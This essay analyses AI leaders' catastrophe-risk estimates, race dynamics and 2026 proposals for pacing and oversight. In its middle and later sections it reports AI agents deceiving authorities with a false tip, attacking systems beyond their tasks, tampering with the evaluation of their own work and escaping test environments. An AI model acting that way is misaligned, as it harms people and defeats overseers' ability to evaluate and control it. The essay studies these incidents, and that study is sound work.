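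Hassabis told Axios that companies will build powerful AI agents because they are useful, but that such agents would also be more dangerous in the wrong hands. He and Amodei both rejected extreme "doomer" scenarios in a debate but saw real risks from increasingly autonomous systems, according to Digital Watch's summary, *The Day After AGI*.

By 14 October 2026, some of this had begun to happen. AI agents had hacked into networks, and Anthropic had discovered that a rogue model had sent police a false tip about a homicide. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026), Hassabis called the hacks "early warning shots". He said they weren't that major because the systems weren't that powerful yet, but that the next ones could be major within a couple of years unless companies and governments did more to secure the systems. The hacks are good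 evidence that AI agents can act in harmful ways nobody intended, but weaker evidence about whether people could contain a more powerful system.

### Why nobody can rank the answers

| | Event | Number or refusal | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | 10% to 25% | October 2023 |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | September 2025 |
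| Altman | Humans lose control of AI, or a few people use it to dominate everyone else | No number | September 2026 |
| Hassabis | "Doom", as his interviewers put it | "Non-zero", and a precise figure is nonsense | Early 2024 |

The table doesn't show that Amodei is the most worried of the three, though he appears to be. Hassabis's "non-zero" could mean 1% or 40%, and even if all three gave numbers, they would be for different events.

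Comparing the bare percentages is misleading because the estimates have different deadlines. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hinton's 10% to 20% is for extinction within thirty years. If the risk stayed constant, which it almost certainly won't, a 20% chance over thirty years would be about 7% per decade, because 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 is about 0.80. On that assumption, Hubinger is more pessimistic than Hinton about the next decade, although his number looks lower. Amodei's answers in the table have no deadline.

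Some predictions also depend on a condition. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment". He could believe that and still think the overall risk is low if he expected companies to solve alignment first.

### Is a number better than a refusal?

There is a strong case for refusing to give a probability. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to calculate how often it ends badly. Published guesses range from 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 99.99% (the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). Hinton, who gives a number himself, told CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess".

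A percentage can also sound more scientific than it is. Axios noted that people inside an AI lab may say 10% to express enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a safety alarm. Hubinger gave his estimate in support of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation post had drawn more than 110 million views. Many people took Hubinger's post for a public relations blunder or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

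The computer scientist Cal Newport had already accused AI leaders of misleading people with such warnings, in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026). The leaders may have a commercial motive, since a technology that could end the world also sounds extremely powerful. But Altman was warning about extinction before OpenAI existed, and a commercial motive wouldn't make the warnings false. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had included the end of humanity among the risk factors for its share sale. This is weak evidence of what its leaders believe, because companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

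There are good reasons to give a number anyway. The disagreement between Hinton and LeCun justifies a wide range, but people can still give one. And people who make decisions about AI act on some rough idea of the risk whether or not they state it. Suppose a precaution would do harm *C*, counting the money spent on it, and would entirely prevent a disaster that would do harm *L*. It is worth taking if the probability of the disaster, *p*, is greater than *C*/*L*. For precautions with a small *C*, such as safety research, "non-zero" may be enough, because *L* is enormous. Delaying AI for years could do far more harm, since on these leaders' own account people would die of diseases that AI might have cured. The larger *C* is, the more it matters whether the risk is 1% or 25%.

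Even so, nobody will be able to check Amodei's 25% estimate by waiting to see what happens. If civilization doesn't survive, there may be nobody left to check it. If it does survive, that will be only weak evidence against his estimate. Amodei gave survival a 75% chance, and someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% gave it 99%, so survival would favor the lower estimate by only 1.32 to 1.

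Forecasts of smaller events are easier to test, especially if they have deadlines. By that standard, Hassabis's October warning is more useful than Amodei's 25%, because people can check within a few years whether AI hacks have become more serious. It would be more useful if he said what would count as a major incident and how likely he thinks one is.

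## Why they keep building, and whether the reasons hold

Amodei gives a 25% chance that AI goes really badly, and his company builds some of the most capable AI in the world. Altman and Hassabis give no figure, but they have also kept building something they call potentially catastrophic. Their reasons overlap enough to set out as one argument:

1. The benefits of AI are too large to give up. All three say this.
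2. If the careful companies stopped, others would build it anyway. Altman and Amodei say this most plainly.
3. The danger depends on how people build AI. All three accept this, and Amodei argues for it at the greatest length.
4. A careful company among the leaders makes the whole industry safer. This is mainly Amodei's claim.

A person could accept everything except the claim about careful companies and conclude that governments should build AI instead, or that everyone should wait.

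### Benefits too large to forgo

Amodei's reasons are partly personal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. In a 2023 post on governing superintelligence, the first reason OpenAI gave for building the technology was that AI would lead to a much better world than people can imagine today.

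Large benefits are a good reason to want AI eventually, but a weaker reason to hurry. People would die waiting for those benefits, but delay could also save lives if it lowered the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.4 percentage points would save about as many lives on average, even if future generations count for nothing. On these rough assumptions, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk by more than that.

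Amodei now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", which covers more than extinction. If even a small part of that reduction applies to extinction, the expected benefits of waiting outweigh the harms, provided that nobody more reckless uses the time to get ahead.

### Others will build it anyway

Altman told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI is "definitely inevitable", according to a transcript from Transcript LOL. Amodei argues that if companies like his stopped, authoritarian states would build it first. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said a slower pace would be better for society. Amodei agreed, but said competition with rival states made an enforceable agreement very hard. McDowell reported that in June Hassabis was also worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs.

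One problem with this reasoning is that these three companies are a large part of the competition. Each can justify building by citing the other two, and every model one of them releases gives the others a reason to hurry. Calling superintelligence "inevitable" also doesn't establish when it will arrive, and superintelligence in 2040 might be much safer than superintelligence in 2028.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes a different response to rivals. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. He then wants a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

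In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Amodei and Lifland both start from the fact that the US lead is short. Amodei says it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months and takes this as a reason not to stop. Lifland sees the short lead as a reason to seek a deal, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

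Amodei is right that one company stopping alone would not stop the others. This is a much weaker argument against companies or countries stopping together, because the rivals would stop too. It is still unclear whether they could agree to stop and check that everyone complied.

### The odds depend on how people build it

Amodei thinks the chance of disaster depends on people's choices. He considers it fundamentally wrong to talk about building AI, as people sometimes do, as if it were rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the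 risks "very small".

This is compatible with his 25%. In an invented case, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if companies are careful and 40% if they are careless, and the two are equally likely. The overall risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%. If people raise the chance of a careful industry from 50% to 80%, the overall risk falls to 16%. The 25% forecast relied on a best guess about what people would do, and they can still act differently.

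But a forecaster would also arrive at 25% if the risk were 22% with care and 28% without it, and the two cases were equally likely. Companies' choices would then make little difference, since even an 80% chance of a careful industry would lower the risk only to about 23%. So we can't tell from the 25% figure whether Amodei is right that the outcome depends on choices rather than chance. That depends on how much risk remains when companies are careful.

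Amodei's critics think a lot of risk remains. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that good work can make the risk small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, and that careless developers could make things much worse. He doubts that competence and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Amodei has good evidence that choices matter, but much less evidence that the best choices available to a company in a race would make the risk very small, since nobody has yet had to control a system far smarter than its makers.

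In August 2026, Altman attacked talk of a "25%" chance of disaster as anti-human. That criticism fits people who accept such a risk for the sake of progress without trying to reduce it, but not Amodei, who thinks people can lower the number. It also doesn't show that the number is wrong. Altman, too, worries about loss of control, and about too few people holding power. In an interview that month with the podcaster David Senra, he objected to people so nervous about the risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", as quoted in TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*.

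Altman told Senra that companies make AI safer more by releasing it, reporting what goes wrong and fixing it than by trying to foresee every problem in a laboratory. He thinks ChatGPT's record with a billion users confirms this, according to the Chinese transcript in Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026). This approach is sensible for mistakes that people can survive and correct, but it doesn't work for a mistake that ends human control. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 also happened during training and testing, before any release.

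### A careful company at the frontier

Amodei justifies Anthropic's existence by what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can use, and its good practices attract talented people, which pushes rivals to adopt the same practices. Amodei says that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

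He concedes there is "a real tension here". A leading company can do more to pull the others up, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension, but that its record supports the strategy overall.

With the invented numbers, a careful company could either lower or raise the overall risk. If it raises the chance of a careful industry from 50% to 60%, the overall risk falls from 25% to 22%. But its presence at the front might also make everyone hurry. If that adds four percentage points to the risk whether or not the industry is careful, the overall risk becomes 0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 44% = 26%, slightly higher than the 25% without the company.

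Mowshowitz thinks the real tradeoff is a bad one. He argues that Anthropic leads its rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence, and that even the best available practices are "woefully inadequate". He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence its rivals from second place. Amodei does say this in a footnote, though he thinks the effect is weaker than from first place.

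The hiring story is decent evidence that rivals copy practices that help them recruit, but those may not be the practices that reduce the risk most. Mowshowitz also points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it does. Whether Anthropic has made the world safer depends partly on how fast the other companies would have moved without it, which nobody can observe. Its record is therefore weaker evidence for the strategy than Amodei suggests.

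### Who profits, and who agreed

Hope and fear can both help an AI company commercially. Promises of cures and abundance attract investors. Warnings make the product sound powerful and can encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Quartz described Amodei's January 2026 essay on risks as partly a "positioning statement". In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the suspicion that Amodei is protecting his market position, arguing that Amodei takes opposing arguments seriously and admits where he could be wrong.

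A careful tone is weak evidence of sincerity, since a good marketer could adopt one too. Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence. But even sincere leaders may be badly placed to judge their own reasons for building AI. People who have spent a decade building something and stand to become enormously rich from it will tend to find the arguments for continuing persuasive. Amodei partly agrees. Axios reported that in his January essay he called it "somewhat awkward" for someone in his job to name AI companies as a source of risk.

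Unlike passengers who board a risky plane, most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would harm have not consented to the risk, and many would refuse it. The usual rule for dangerous activities is that expecting strangers to benefit on average does not justify exposing them to a serious risk of death.

The leaders accept part of this. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but that it didn't yet know how to design a process for this. Altman told Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", and Amodei wrote that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology. They could also reply that stopping would harm people without their consent, because patients would die who would otherwise have lived.

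That reply is reasonable, but it supports letting the public choose between the risks, not leaving the choice to the companies. Having a say in how people use AI is also different from having a say in whether anyone builds superintelligence. Elected governments could give the public a say in whether to build it, but until they do, the companies are deciding by default.

### If AI is a normal technology

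All of this assumes that AI will be extraordinarily powerful fairly soon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Better AI methods come first, then useful products, then adoption by people and organizations. Adoption is slow, especially in places such as hospitals, where mistakes can do serious harm. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to reorganize whole buildings around them. If AI follows this pattern, both extremes the leaders describe become less likely, and people have time to deal with problems as they appear.

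Altman has conceded part of this. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he expected software businesses to face much more disruption very quickly. He told Senra that he had got the speed wrong, because people keep buying from the same companies and using familiar tools. He said he still clicks through his email and copies text between chat apps, as he has for twenty years, even though he has Codex, OpenAI's AI agent for computer work. According to Huxiu, he was somewhat glad of the delay because it makes the transition smoother.

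His admission supports Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption but has little bearing on how capable AI will become. On capability, recent evidence favors the lab leaders. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by the end of November 2026 AI had solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Some of the dangers don't depend on the wider economy adopting AI. An AI company can use its models to build better ones without waiting for hospitals or banks, and a rogue agent can harm people who don't use AI. Slow adoption may therefore delay the benefits more than the dangers. That would weaken the leaders' argument, which relies on large benefits arriving soon.

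### How the argument changed in 2026

During 2026, all three leaders emphasized shared limits more. They still wanted to build, but they increasingly said that companies could not be careful enough on their own.

On 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a US standards body modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and that the world had a "precious window" to prepare (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

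Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis hoped the body would be working by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Testing would later become mandatory, The Decoder reported, and the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Axios noted that Amodei wanted a stricter federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from the day it opened. Hassabis's version would probably be quicker to set up, but companies could decline to take part during the voluntary stage, which might cover some of the "few short years" he is worried about.

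In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, which he calls "pacing". The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He wrote that this was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of OpenAI's agents together attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to interfere with the evaluation of their own work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei thought a more capable, equally misaligned group could have caused a catastrophe, and that such a group might exist within 6 to 12 months. He also wrote that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

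He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have. Second, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, they would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. In November he added principles for US legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones.

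Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 and still thinks he was right. He argues that the models then were so simple that studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Now, he says, researchers have systems worth studying, so extra time would be more useful. This is a good reason for his change of view, but it applies only to technical research. Governments could have used extra time in 2023 to prepare laws and institutions.

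Altman's shift looks sharper, although he had already written in April that OpenAI might sometimes need to work with governments and rival developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". In August he warned against trading liberty for safety. By mid-September he was saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

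On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said they wanted to keep building AI, but also to limit how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities, and gave the same reason for both, which was to keep people in control. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

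They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words or word fragments that actually come next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity can be calculated exactly, but it is a rough guide to danger. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they hack computers, depending on their later training and the tools they can use.

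Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. For now that is about right, since a limit with no number or enforcer doesn't stop anyone. The pledge never to build superintelligence at the cost of human control is clearer. Amodei has similarly pledged that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. In both cases the company itself judges whether the condition is met.

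### What the companies have done

OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had acted in unexpected ways while searching US government websites, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). It was the company's second pause. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents had again escaped from a secure test environment, even though OpenAI had improved its security after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that the company will stop work for safety reasons, at least after something has gone wrong in public.

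Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

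Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He expects the waiting period to have a larger effect, and estimates that keeping it at 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He estimates a delay of about two months if the waiting period were 60 to 90 days and applied to every improvement in a model.

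Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week delay may use up a good part of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. The delay may still be worthwhile if it makes the next model safer or harder to steal. But a company that gives up that much of its lead for so little effect on timing has a strong reason to want its rivals to slow down too, and it can't make them do so by example alone.
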